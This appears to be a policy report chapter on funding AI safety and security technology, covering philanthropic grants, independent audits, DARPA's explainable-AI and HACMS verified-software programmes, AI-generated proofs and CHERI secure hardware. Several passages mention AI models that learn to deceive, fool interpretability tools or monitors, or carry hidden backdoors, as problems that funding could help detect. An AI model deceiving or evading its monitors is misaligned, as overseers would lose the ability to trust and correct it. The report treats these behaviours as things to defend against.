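Philanthropy is a much larger source of safety money. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These sums cover more than research, and many of the grants run for several years. Even so, they are well above the roughly $100 million a year that Fist, Burga and Hwang estimated for technical research on misuse and misalignment, so a public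 fund would now make less of a difference than that estimate implies.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 and led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on mathematical theory and experiments that could give people more confidence that an AI system is aligned. The grant was announced in July (Pirate Wires, 2026). According to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

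Resolution received more in one grant than Goodfire raised in its largest round, without having to promise a return. Part of the grant is conditional, which gives the donor some of the protection that venture investors get from investing in rounds. Grants, like equity, can therefore fund an ambitious safety organisation quickly and limit the funder's loss if it fails.

Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It still expects to reject many good proposals. But it says the main limit on its impact is its staff's time, and it believes there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

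If that is right, public money can displace safety work even when it displaces no private money. A start-up that hires ten alignment researchers from non-profits adds ten jobs but may add few researchers to the field. The formula for added spending leaves out this effect because it covers only money. A fund could reduce the problem by paying to train people, or by supporting companies that recruit from other parts of computing.

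### Where public money would add something

A public stake in a company like Goodfire would probably add very little. If Goodfire wanted only $150 million in February 2026, $20 million from the state would have displaced $20 million of private money. The state would have owned about 1.6 percent of the company, too little to redirect its research. A work programme like In-Q-Tel's would have given the state more influence.

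The case for public money is stronger for independent audits. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset that developer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce is accepting no payment for its six-week assessment, although OpenAI is covering computing costs. Someone else therefore has to pay the auditors' salaries. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would cost far more than a short pilot.

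Donors could fund this work, but some of the new money may come from sources close to the developers. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and a future stock-market listing of Anthropic could greatly increase funding for AI safety. An auditor of OpenAI that relied on the OpenAI Foundation for money would have much the same conflict of interest as one that OpenAI paid directly. Public money would avoid that conflict, provided the government did not own shares in the company being audited.

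Buying equity is a poor way to fund this work. Transluce, a non-profit, has no shares to sell, and an investor in a for-profit auditor would want the auditor to keep its largest clients happy. Grants or long government contracts would suit the work better.

Money also cannot buy access that a developer refuses to give. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends and for any further access, and OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, also with limited access, in which six people worked at OpenAI for four months. Both organisations are allowed to tell the public how the restrictions affected their work. A government that wanted auditors to see more would probably have to require it by law or in its own AI contracts.

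Some tools also lack an obvious private buyer. One would test whether a model has learned to fool the interpretability tools used in its training. A developer might not want to pay for this test because the results could delay a profitable release, and an auditor might not be able to afford to develop it. Another tool would let a public agency look for backdoors in a model without the developer's help. A public fund could pay for either through a development contract.

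## DARPA's programmes in explainable AI and verified software

For decades, DARPA has written development contracts for neglected technologies. Two of its programmes covered technologies similar to those the UK's Sovereign AI fund now wants to back. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017 and used formal verification to protect vehicles from hackers. Explainable AI (XAI) began in 2017 and tried to help people understand the machine learning systems they rely on.

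DARPA works much like ARPA-E, with temporary programme managers who fund competing teams for a few years. Managers at both agencies can depart from reviewers' scores, which makes each agency's overall effect hard to measure. DARPA's effect is also hard to measure because an idea from one programme may appear a decade later in a product from a company that DARPA never funded.

DARPA's best-known programmes are also the successful ones. In 2023 DARPA picked HACMS as its most impactful programme with ten years' hindsight, according to *SMACCM*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group whose software HACMS used. HACMS is therefore better evidence of what DARPA can do when a programme succeeds than of what it usually achieves.

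### Explaining AI to its users

XAI was intended for people who depend on an AI system's recommendations. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's alerts to report. Many alerts are false, and the analyst can't see why the system raised them.

DARPA backed three approaches to explainable AI. Some teams modified neural networks to learn more understandable features or to produce explanations along with their answers. Others built models whose structure people could follow, such as lists of rules. A third group observed how an AI system's outputs changed with its inputs, without examining its internals, and built a simpler model that imitated it.

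Eleven teams worked on these methods and on ways to present the explanations. A twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, a topic already included in Gunning's (2016) briefing for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. This was sensible because an accurate explanation is of little use to an analyst who misreads it.

The first round of experiments was to compare four conditions:

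- the new system with no explanations
- the same system with full explanations
- the same system with partial explanations
- a standard, unexplainable system

The first two conditions use the same underlying system, so comparing them isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the explainable system with the standard one shows whether the teams gave up accuracy to make their models easier to explain. The researchers planned to measure users' satisfaction, understanding of the system and task performance, and whether users trusted the system when they should.

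Explanations can increase users' trust in a system without improving their decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a user accepts 70 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 80 good decisions. With explanations, the user accepts 78 of the right ones but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones, which again makes 80 good decisions. The user accepts 96 recommendations instead of 80 but decides no better overall, because the explanations made the wrong recommendations more persuasive too.

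*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, found that transparent systems do not necessarily lead to more trust or better performance. Explanations can also make people trust a system too much, even when the system or the explanation is poor. A fund should therefore not judge an auditing tool by how much auditors like it.

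DARPA planned to end its explainable AI programme with a library of software toolkits that others could develop further. In its call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, DARPA said the toolkits would be available for "transition into defense or commercial applications". The plan made the results easy to share but did not commit any agency to using them.

### Did DARPA pick the right direction?

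DARPA saw that people would need to understand neural networks and made this a priority before chatbots were in wide use. It is less clear whether it picked the right methods. An explanation that helps an analyst judge an alert may be useless to an auditor looking for a hidden backdoor. The sealed-box approach is especially weak at finding backdoors, because a simple model that imitates an AI system on ordinary inputs will miss behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off.

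Some XAI work resembled today's interpretability research. A team led by Charles River Analytics looked inside neural networks to find how they represented concepts that people use. It then ran experiments that included or removed those concepts and recorded how the network's behaviour changed. Interpretability researchers now do something similar when they alter a feature inside a language model to see the effect.

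But this similarity does not show that XAI led to the later work. When DARPA designed the programme, by Gunning and Aha's own account, researchers could already visualise the layers of image-recognition networks and link parts of a network to concepts. The methods behind companies like Goodfire owe more to AI developers' laboratories, notably the research Chris Olah led at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic. XAI probably helped by training researchers and giving the problem prestige, though it is hard to say how much of that would have happened anyway.

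DARPA responded reasonably to this uncertainty. It defined a problem and funded several kinds of solution, including some that examined the network's internals. A fund that had invested only in methods that imitate a model from the outside would have little to offer an auditor today. For the same reason, small stakes in competing interpretability methods are preferable to a large stake in one, at least until tests on deceptive models show which of them work.

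### Hacking a drone and a helicopter

HACMS measured success much more simply, by whether professional hackers could still take over the vehicle. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by three successive managers of the programme, reports that it began by giving these hackers, called the Red Team, six weeks with each vehicle and its source code. They found serious flaws in every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves.

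The programme worked on cars and trucks as well as aircraft. The aircraft project cost $18 million over four and a half years and brought together Boeing, Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian group. They tried their methods on the quadcopter, whose design was public, before moving to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

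For the first test, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They also proved that the drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The Red Team then had another six weeks to attack the drone and could not break in.

Most manufacturers can't rewrite everything, so the next version mixed trusted and untrusted software. It ran on seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. The Australian group had proved that every behaviour of seL4's code matches its specification, and that a program running on it cannot alter another program's data unless the system's access rules allow it.

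Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explain how Boeing's engineers added this protection to the helicopter's mission computer, which handles tasks such as navigation and communication with the ground:

1. They put the existing software, unchanged, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running on seL4. This added no security but made the next step possible.
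2. They split the software into separate compartments with narrow channels between them.
3. They rebuilt the most important parts, including communication with the ground, to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in a compartment running ordinary Linux.
4. They analysed which parts could affect the helicopter's flight if an attacker took over another part.

DARPA then gave the Red Team full control of the Linux compartment. The hackers could destroy the software inside it but could not get out or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a route by itself, with a safety pilot on board, and stayed safe throughout while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. In earlier flight tests, the pilot had noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

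This evidence is unusually good for a research programme, because skilled attackers tested the vehicles before and after the changes. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so checking the sender of each message would have blocked some attacks even without formal verification. Nobody gave a second team the same money to redesign the drone by conventional means. The Linux test comes closest to testing the proofs, because the attackers were already inside and seL4's isolation contained them.

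The helicopter's flight tests also took place 18 months early, which suggests the programme moved quickly. But seL4 already existed, as did CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code). Fisher and colleagues call the two crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. DARPA recognised a technology that was nearly ready and put it into vehicles, which is easier than choosing a research direction from scratch.

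### What the proofs did not cover

DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment. That is true only if the assumptions behind the proofs hold. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and attackers had no physical access. Its analysis of the quadcopter also assumed strong cryptography and left out radio jamming. CHERI, a secure processor design that also began with DARPA money, addresses some hardware weaknesses.

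The software had gaps too. The seL4 proofs did not cover attackers who learn secrets by measuring how long operations take. The helicopter's networking code was ordinary, unverified C, although encryption limited what an attacker could do with it. The language used for the rebuilt parts prevented crashes and memory errors but did not prove that the code behaved as intended. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that the final step of inferring the whole vehicle's security from the separate proofs remained informal.

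Such assumptions can fail in practice. Researchers testing compilers in 2011 found bugs even in CompCert, in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. They found none in its verified middle part, though every other compiler they tested had bugs there.

A compartment like the helicopter's could also hold an untrusted AI agent. Verified walls could stop the agent from changing files or contacting other machines without permission, but its permitted outputs could still be unsafe. The helicopter's mission computer can check the camera's data before using it, but people have no equally reliable way to detect misleading advice or a hidden backdoor in code.

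### From demonstration to routine use

Fisher and colleagues hoped that military contracts would begin to require proofs of correctness. They hoped companies would learn to supply these proofs, then use the same skills to make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps. During the last phase, the researchers studied how to apply their tools to ground robots, satellites and networked weapons.

DARPA reports that it has since used the tools successfully on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that they have reached parts of the US government and private industry. DARPA does not say how many systems use them. By 2018, companies were using seL4 in aerospace and internet-connected devices, according to Klein and colleagues.

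There is less evidence of the hoped-for purchasing requirement. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, reports that the programme's success led to a clause in a US defence authorisation act, but the clause only required the Pentagon to study such methods. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) still lists a panel on whether certification helps or hinders innovation, with speakers from Collins Aerospace, Thales and Britain's defence laboratory.

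Tools that take less effort to use but give weaker guarantees spread more easily. Facebook built one called Infer, which checks a programmer's changes in under ten minutes and blocks certain kinds of bug. Programmers can use it in their normal work without an expert in mathematical proof. Fisher and colleagues expected full proofs to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, legal liability or insurers demanded them.

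HACMS therefore had a better start than most safety technologies could expect, with a persuasive demonstration, a rich potential customer in the same department and, from 2014, a kernel that anyone could use for free. Verification still did not become a standard requirement. Free software also helps adoption more than it helps shareholders, so a venture fund that owned part of seL4's maker might have earned very little from the kernel's success.

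### When AI writes the proofs

The main obstacle used to be labour. Fisher and colleagues collected figures for several verified systems, and the last column below shows the lines of proof per line of code.

| Verified software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years | Proof lines per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 | 48 |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 | 9 |
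| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | not given | 35 |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | under 2 | 100 |

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11. The verified kernel thus took 6.5 times as much work as the code alone, excluding nine more person-years spent on tools. The blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) estimated that verified software cost only two to three times as much as ordinary software. It also attributed most of the cost to labour, since people had written almost all of seL4's proofs by hand.

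AI has changed this quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification firm. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library, which is three times the length of the original seL4 proof. No human team could have produced proofs on that scale, though length is a poor measure of quality, and proving particular security properties is easier than proving that a program does everything it should.

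In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. The proof runs to more than three million lines (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that another AI system can prove up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

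These results have made some of HACMS's advice out of date. Fisher and colleagues told developers not to verify existing code, because it is much easier to write a program and its proof together, but Claude has since verified existing libraries.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part is now writing the specification and choosing realistic assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the point is sound. A banking program could be proven never to crash and still send money to the wrong account if its specification doesn't define who should be paid.

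A rough calculation with seL4's figures shows how specification work could limit the savings from AI. If AI cut all 11 person-years of proof work by 90 percent and left the other two unchanged, the total would fall from 13 person-years to 2 + 1.1 = 3.1. If two of those 11 years went into specifications that AI did not speed up, the total would be 2 + 2 + 0.9 = 4.9 person-years, with about two-fifths spent on specifications.

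A public investor who bought into an ordinary proof-writing company now would be competing with work that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already fund. Public money would be better spent on specifications. Hospitals and power companies could all use a well-tested public specification for the software they share, but a firm that published one would struggle to charge for it. Grants or development contracts therefore suit specifications better than equity does.

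### A prize for finding flaws

DARPA has also offered prizes through its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built AI systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in the code used for the final. Together, the seven finalists found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize.

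Planted flaws made the contest easy to score, and teams could choose their own methods. A safety fund could run its tests for hidden backdoors as a similar contest. Small firms would still need funding while they worked, because prize money comes only at the end.

A contest is less suitable when nobody can plant a realistic example of the problem. Researchers can hide a backdoor in a model, but a model that had learned to deceive by itself might conceal its deception differently. Finding 54 of 70 planted flaws also does not show how many real ones remain. A proof, by contrast, can rule out a whole class of flaw wherever its assumptions hold.

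The prize has probably had little lasting effect on AI's ability to find flaws. By October 2026 Anthropic was saying that AI could easily find and exploit bugs, and commercial developers had strong reasons to build that ability without a prize. DARPA may have made more difference by directing the teams toward repairing flaws, which helps defenders more than attackers.

### Plans for a federal programme

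In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on AI interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as collaborators. The plan recommended the programme but did not fund it.

A month earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had published a more detailed proposal. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommended a research consortium under DARPA and NSF. AI companies would contribute access to their models and computing power in return for early access to the results. They would keep the commercial rights, and the government could use the results freely for its own purposes.

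The consortium would give independent researchers access to private models, which funding alone can't secure. But it could also waste public money. Kraprayoon lists government-funded researchers "working on their deployment challenges" among the benefits to companies, which would probably pay to solve many of those problems themselves. A better agreement would reserve the public researchers for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as testing whether a model has learned to fool its monitors.

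Kraprayoon also proposed a fellowship for young researchers, some of whom would spend fixed terms handing out small, fast grants. It would cost about $40 million a year including the grants, though a pilot could start with $5 million to $10 million. Kraprayoon calls earlier fast-grant schemes "wildly effective" because more than a tenth of their projects led to transformative results. Without a comparison to similar projects that waited for slower grants, this figure doesn't show that speed made the difference. Training more researchers is easier to justify, given the shortage of people that Coefficient Giving describes.

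The most useful idea for a technology without customers is an advance market commitment, a government's promise to buy a product that meets a set standard once it exists. Kraprayoon suggests using one for technologies with clear milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training large models. HACMS had a convincing test but no promised order. With such a promise, investors could judge a secure product by its chance of passing the test instead of guessing whether anyone would want it.

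## CHERI and the problem of getting secure hardware adopted

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor design that blocks a large class of software attacks. Researchers began work on it in 2010, the chip designer Arm built a full prototype, and Microsoft and Google have invested in it. Like the verified helicopter software, CHERI worked in trials but then struggled to find buyers, and by late 2026 hardly any product on sale contained it.

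### How a memory error becomes an attack

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. A program finds its data using pointers, which store the number, or address, of the cell where each piece of data begins. In C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems, nothing automatically stops a program from using a pointer to reach the wrong cell.

Suppose a program sets aside 16 cells for a user's name, starting at cell 1000, and an attacker enters 24 characters. A program that doesn't check the length copies all 24, and the last eight overwrite cells 1016 to 1023. If those cells held the address of the program's next instruction, the attacker can make the program run something else. Another common mistake is to keep using a pointer after the program has released the memory it points to, which may by then hold different data.

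These are memory-safety errors. *About CHERI* (Moore, 2025) cites Microsoft's finding that they made up about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in its products every year from 2006 to 2018. The share varies by software. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6.4 percent of the published vulnerabilities in seven open-source databases were memory-safety errors, though its method excluded doubtful cases and probably undercounted.

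### Pointers that carry their own limits

CHERI replaces ordinary pointers with "capabilities". On Arm's prototype a capability takes up 128 bits instead of 64, plus one validity bit that programs cannot set for themselves. It works as follows:

1. When a program sets aside memory, it receives a capability that contains the address, the limits of the area and a list of permissions, such as reading or writing.
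2. The program can derive a new capability with narrower limits or fewer permissions, but never a more powerful one.
3. Each time the program uses a capability, the chip checks its validity bit, limits and permissions, and refuses the access if any check fails.
4. If anyone overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the chip clears the validity bit, so an attacker cannot forge one.

An access to n cells starting at address a has to satisfy

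base ≤ a and a + n ≤ limit

In the example, the base is 1000 and the limit is 1016. The 17th character would go in cell 1016, and 1016 + 1 is over the limit, so the chip blocks the write.

Limits alone do not stop a program from using memory it has already released. The operating system can deal with this by finding and cancelling old capabilities, which adds complexity.

Programmers can also use capabilities to divide a program into compartments, each of which can reach only the memory it needs. This resembles the wall around the camera software in Boeing's helicopter, but the compartments can be much smaller. The technique is less mature than CHERI's basic memory protection, according to *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

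### How many attacks it would stop

The UK government usually claims that CHERI blocks "up to 70%" of the most common cyberattacks. That figure appears to be the share of vulnerabilities that involve memory safety, not the share that CHERI would prevent. Microsoft's security researchers estimated that CHERI would have blocked at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. If 70 percent of all vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors, CHERI would block at least 0.70 × 0.67, or about 47 percent, of the total. For flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, the share is 35 to 61 percent, depending on whether the system also protects released memory.

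Even 47 percent would be a remarkable result for a single change to a processor. But these figures are estimates from studying old flaws, and many attacks, such as tricking someone into revealing a password, don't need a software flaw. Joly's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* describes how Microsoft researchers exploited two vulnerabilities on a CHERI operating system to find its remaining weak points.

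### What the protection costs

Meignan--Masson and colleagues compared CHERI with Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), which gives each block of memory a tag and checks that the pointer has a matching tag. There are only 16 possible tags, so an attacker can sometimes get past MTE by luck.

| | CHERI | MTE |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against out-of-bounds access | Certain, within the limits set for each pointer | Probable |
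| Slowdown on databases | 20–60% | About 10% |
| Work to adapt the software | Significant | Small |
| Hardware used in the test | Research prototype | Commercial server |

CHERI's larger pointers take up more of the processor's fast memory, which slows programs that use many pointers. *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) found that Python programs took 1.4 to 2 times as long to run with CHERI, and attributed a significant part of the slowdown to the compiler. A commercial chip with better tools would probably be faster than the prototype, but a buyer choosing today can get most of the protection from MTE with a much smaller slowdown.

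The amount of work needed to adapt software to CHERI is disputed. Capabilities Limited (2021), a spin-out from the Cambridge laboratory that helped invent CHERI, adapted parts of a desktop computer's software in a three-month pilot and judged the approach feasible. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory later ran a broader test, giving 15 teams from industry and universities up to a year to adapt their own software.

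Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, analysed the teams' reports. Some code needed almost no changes, but many teams had to reduce the scope of their projects. They struggled with unstable tools, outdated instructions and software libraries that nobody had adapted for CHERI. One team working on drone software could not install a Python package because two common mathematical libraries it relied on were missing. The teams also did little to test whether their software had become more secure, so the study is better evidence of how much work it takes to adapt software to CHERI than of how much security this adds.

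CHERI Alliance's *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*, a response from the technology's trade body, points out that the teams used an early prototype whose software was still changing. That is fair, and several of the problems should shrink with time. But some libraries will still be missing until CHERI has enough users to make adapting them worthwhile.

### Who paid for the prototype

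DARPA supported the original CHERI research at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, a Californian research institute, from 2010, and Arm joined in 2014 (Watson, 2024). In 2019 the UK launched Digital Security by Design, a programme with £70 million of public money and an expected £117 million from industry. More than half of the public money, £37.5 million, went to an Arm-led project to build Morello, a computer board with a high-performance CHERI processor. Arm made a limited number of boards for researchers and companies to try.

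The *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for UKRI, the government's research funding agency, counts just over £238 million of private investment, twice the target.

| Type of private investment | Amount | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | £4.4 million | Companies' agreed contributions to funded projects |
| Accompanying | £102 million | Extra spending on funded projects, mostly by Arm on Morello |
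| Aligned | £132 million | Separate work on related technology by firms such as Microsoft and Google |

Arm's spending is fairly good evidence of crowding in. Arm had little commercial reason to spend about £100 million on a processor nobody had asked to buy, so it probably would not have built Morello without the grant. The aligned investment is harder to attribute to the programme, because Microsoft and Google had their own reasons to work on memory safety. RSM decided a comparison group was not feasible, and 21 of the 25 people it interviewed for the final evaluation had received awards. The £238 million is therefore an estimate of related spending, not of F, the private money the programme attracted.

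### Why the prototype did not spread

The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard design that phone makers would use, which would have opened a huge market. The evaluation concluded that this was unlikely in the medium term. CHERI would compete for space on the chip with features that customers had requested, and the companies that make the main operating systems would have to adapt enormous amounts of code. These companies had no reason to start unless a major supplier demanded it.

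According to RSM, chip makers won't produce a processor that has no software, programmers won't write software for a processor that doesn't exist, and consumers don't ask for either because they are largely unaware of the risk. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made much the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *CHERI Security Hardware Program Essential to UK Security, Says Government*: "The market is not asking for it and the vendors are not producing it."

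Better information would only partly solve this. A customer can compare the price and speed of two devices, but cannot easily tell which would resist more attacks. The evaluation also cites survey evidence that many consumers worry about cybersecurity but few will pay extra for it. A manufacturer that adds CHERI therefore bears a cost for a benefit its customers may never notice.

Companies have other ways to reduce memory errors. Meignan--Masson and colleagues report that the share of Android's security flaws that involved memory fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024 as Google introduced other protections. Rewriting old software in a safer language used to be too expensive for many companies, but AI can now do more of that work. AI could also make it cheaper to adapt software to CHERI. Hardware protection seems most likely to remain valuable in equipment that runs old code for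 decades, such as military vehicles and power stations.

An advance market commitment, like the one Kraprayoon suggested for secure computing clusters, could break the deadlock. Suppose a company must spend £20 million to develop a CHERI chip, which will earn £50 million if software and buyers follow and nothing if they don't. Leaving out manufacturing costs, the investment is worthwhile only if the chance of success, p, is above 40 percent. Now suppose the government promises to buy £15 million of working chips if no other market appears. The company should invest if

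50p + 15(1 − p) > 20

which is true when p is above about 14 percent. A £15 million grant would lower the threshold further, to 10 percent, but the government would pay even if the chip never worked. An order costs nothing if the chip fails, and it puts real devices into use, which gives programmers a reason to adapt their software.

### A smaller chip and a different market

In September 2022 Microsoft announced a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside industrial machines and household devices. This was a more promising route to adoption because a new device of this kind often has little old software to adapt. Microsoft based its version on RISC-V, an open standard that any company can use to design a processor without paying Arm. Digital Security by Design then paid lowRISC, a non-profit chip developer, to make test boards.

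RSM credits this work with prompting the first announcements of commercial CHERI chips. The programme did not foresee the best market, but its managers noticed a private company's idea and moved money toward it. This would have been much harder for a public investor that had put all its money into the phone-chip plan.

Commercial progress has still been slower than companies expected. Codasip, a European processor designer, announced the first commercial CHERI implementation in October 2023, but it was still not on sale when RSM finished its evaluation in July 2025. SCI Semiconductor, a Sheffield start-up, planned to launch its ICENI chips in 2025. By September 2026 it had made its first devices and won orders worth more than £2 million, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5m to ramp up production of memory safe chips* (2026). Two months later Hackett (2026), in *SCI Semiconductor*,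 still described the chips as in development. SCI probably has early devices that customers can test but is not yet producing them in volume.

The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) likewise found that most users were still running evaluations, prototypes or early pilots. It lists incomplete standards, gaps in certification and limited demand among the barriers. This is credible evidence of slow adoption, since a trade body has an incentive to overstate its technology's success.

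### The state as shareholder and customer

SCI is a rare example of a secure hardware company with state-backed venture investment. The Northern Powerhouse Investment Fund II, which the state-owned British Business Bank operates, backed SCI's funding rounds of £2.5 million in 2025 and £5 million in 2026. The fund exists to support businesses in northern England, so its investment in SCI is not evidence that officials were looking for a technology that stood out for its safety.

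CHERI is still a strong candidate for that description. It protects computers against attackers, including those who use AI to find flaws, and does little to make AI more capable. SCI's next processor will include an AI accelerator from Google, but it is meant for small devices rather than for training large models.

Whether SCI needed public shareholders is less clear. Mercia's *Start-up behind world’s first ‘memory-safe’ chip raises £5m*, an announcement by one of the fund's managers, calls the 2026 round "heavily oversubscribed". If that is accurate, private investors offered more than the company would accept, and the state's money probably displaced some of theirs. The state's money may have done more good in the 2025 round, because SCI had less to show investors then.

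SCI has also won £7.7 million in government contracts, slightly more than it raised in the two rounds combined. In November 2025, UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* announced nearly £15 million for SCI, lowRISC and the chip maker EnSilica to develop CHERI hardware, and £6.1 million for software and tools. Like In-Q-Tel's work programmes, these contracts specify what the companies must build. But they mainly pay for development, and a company can complete one without finding a lasting customer.

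The government has also started to work on demand. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) describes a publicly funded effort to combine demand from priority sectors, run real deployments and influence procurement. Asking for memory safety in public procurement would send a much stronger signal than another prototype. The 2024 DSIT study recommended that public bodies make it a recommendation or a requirement when they buy technology, with guidance on which methods qualify.

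A rule requiring CHERI by name would favour a few suppliers, and people interviewed for the evaluation doubted that the government could impose one. A general memory-safety rule would let buyers choose CHERI, MTE or a safer programming language. It makes sense to specify the problem and leave the method open, as with the Air Force's grants. Customers may then choose a cheaper method, which is a risk for CHERI's investors.

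The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may create some demand sooner. It makes manufacturers responsible for the security of connected products throughout their lifetimes, with full enforcement due in December 2027. Malenko (2026) presents CHERI as one way to comply. The law doesn't require CHERI, but it makes selling insecure products more expensive.

### Chips that can prove what they are running

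CHERI protects a computer from attackers, while many proposed security features for AI chips would let an outsider check what the owner is doing. For example, a regulator might want to confirm that a data centre is running an approved model, or that a chip has not reached a country under export controls.

Proof of what a chip is running is called remote attestation. It usually works like this:

1. As the machine starts up, a small protected component calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
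2. The outsider sends a random number, which prevents the machine from replaying an old answer.
3. The component signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.

Nvidia already sells AI chips with attestation, which lets customers check that a rented machine is protecting their data and models from the cloud company that owns it. Customers want this feature, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to fund the work, and a public investor can add little to the basic version.

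Attestation shows which software the machine loaded, but that software may still be unsafe. An attacker might also exploit a memory error after the check, which CHERI could help prevent. lowRISC has announced that the next version of OpenTitan, an open-source design for the protected component, will support CHERI, according to the CHERI Alliance's *AI Doesn’t Need a Kill Switch. It Needs Boundaries*. This could bring CHERI into AI data centres without redesigning the AI chips.

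A location check can use the same secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the distance d is limited by

d ≤ 300 × t / 2

where t is the reply time in milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the key is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves nothing, since the network may just be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and leaves it in an approved country while the chip goes elsewhere, so it depends on protection against physical attack. CHERI does not provide that protection.

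Location checks have a weaker market than attestation, because the buyer gains little and may fear surveillance. Nvidia developed location software in 2025 but planned to make it optional, and a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed to make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sold abroad. Such a requirement would create demand immediately, because a manufacturer could not export without meeting it.

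The AI chip market could move faster than CHERI's once such a rule existed. A few companies design most of the advanced chips and a few large customers buy them, so adoption would not depend on persuading thousands of device makers. But this concentration limits what a public venture fund can do. A start-up with a better location check needs Nvidia or another large chip maker to build it in, just as CHERI needed Arm.

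A fund could pay for work that chip makers have less reason to do, such as independent attacks on the secret keys or open designs that rival governments can inspect. It could also negotiate for security features while a chip is still being designed. The UK's Sovereign AI fund has bought shares in the AI chip start-up Olix (UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*). Adding attestation during design would probably cost far less than redesigning a finished chip, though Olix's customers would still have to want it.

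## The UK's Sovereign AI fund

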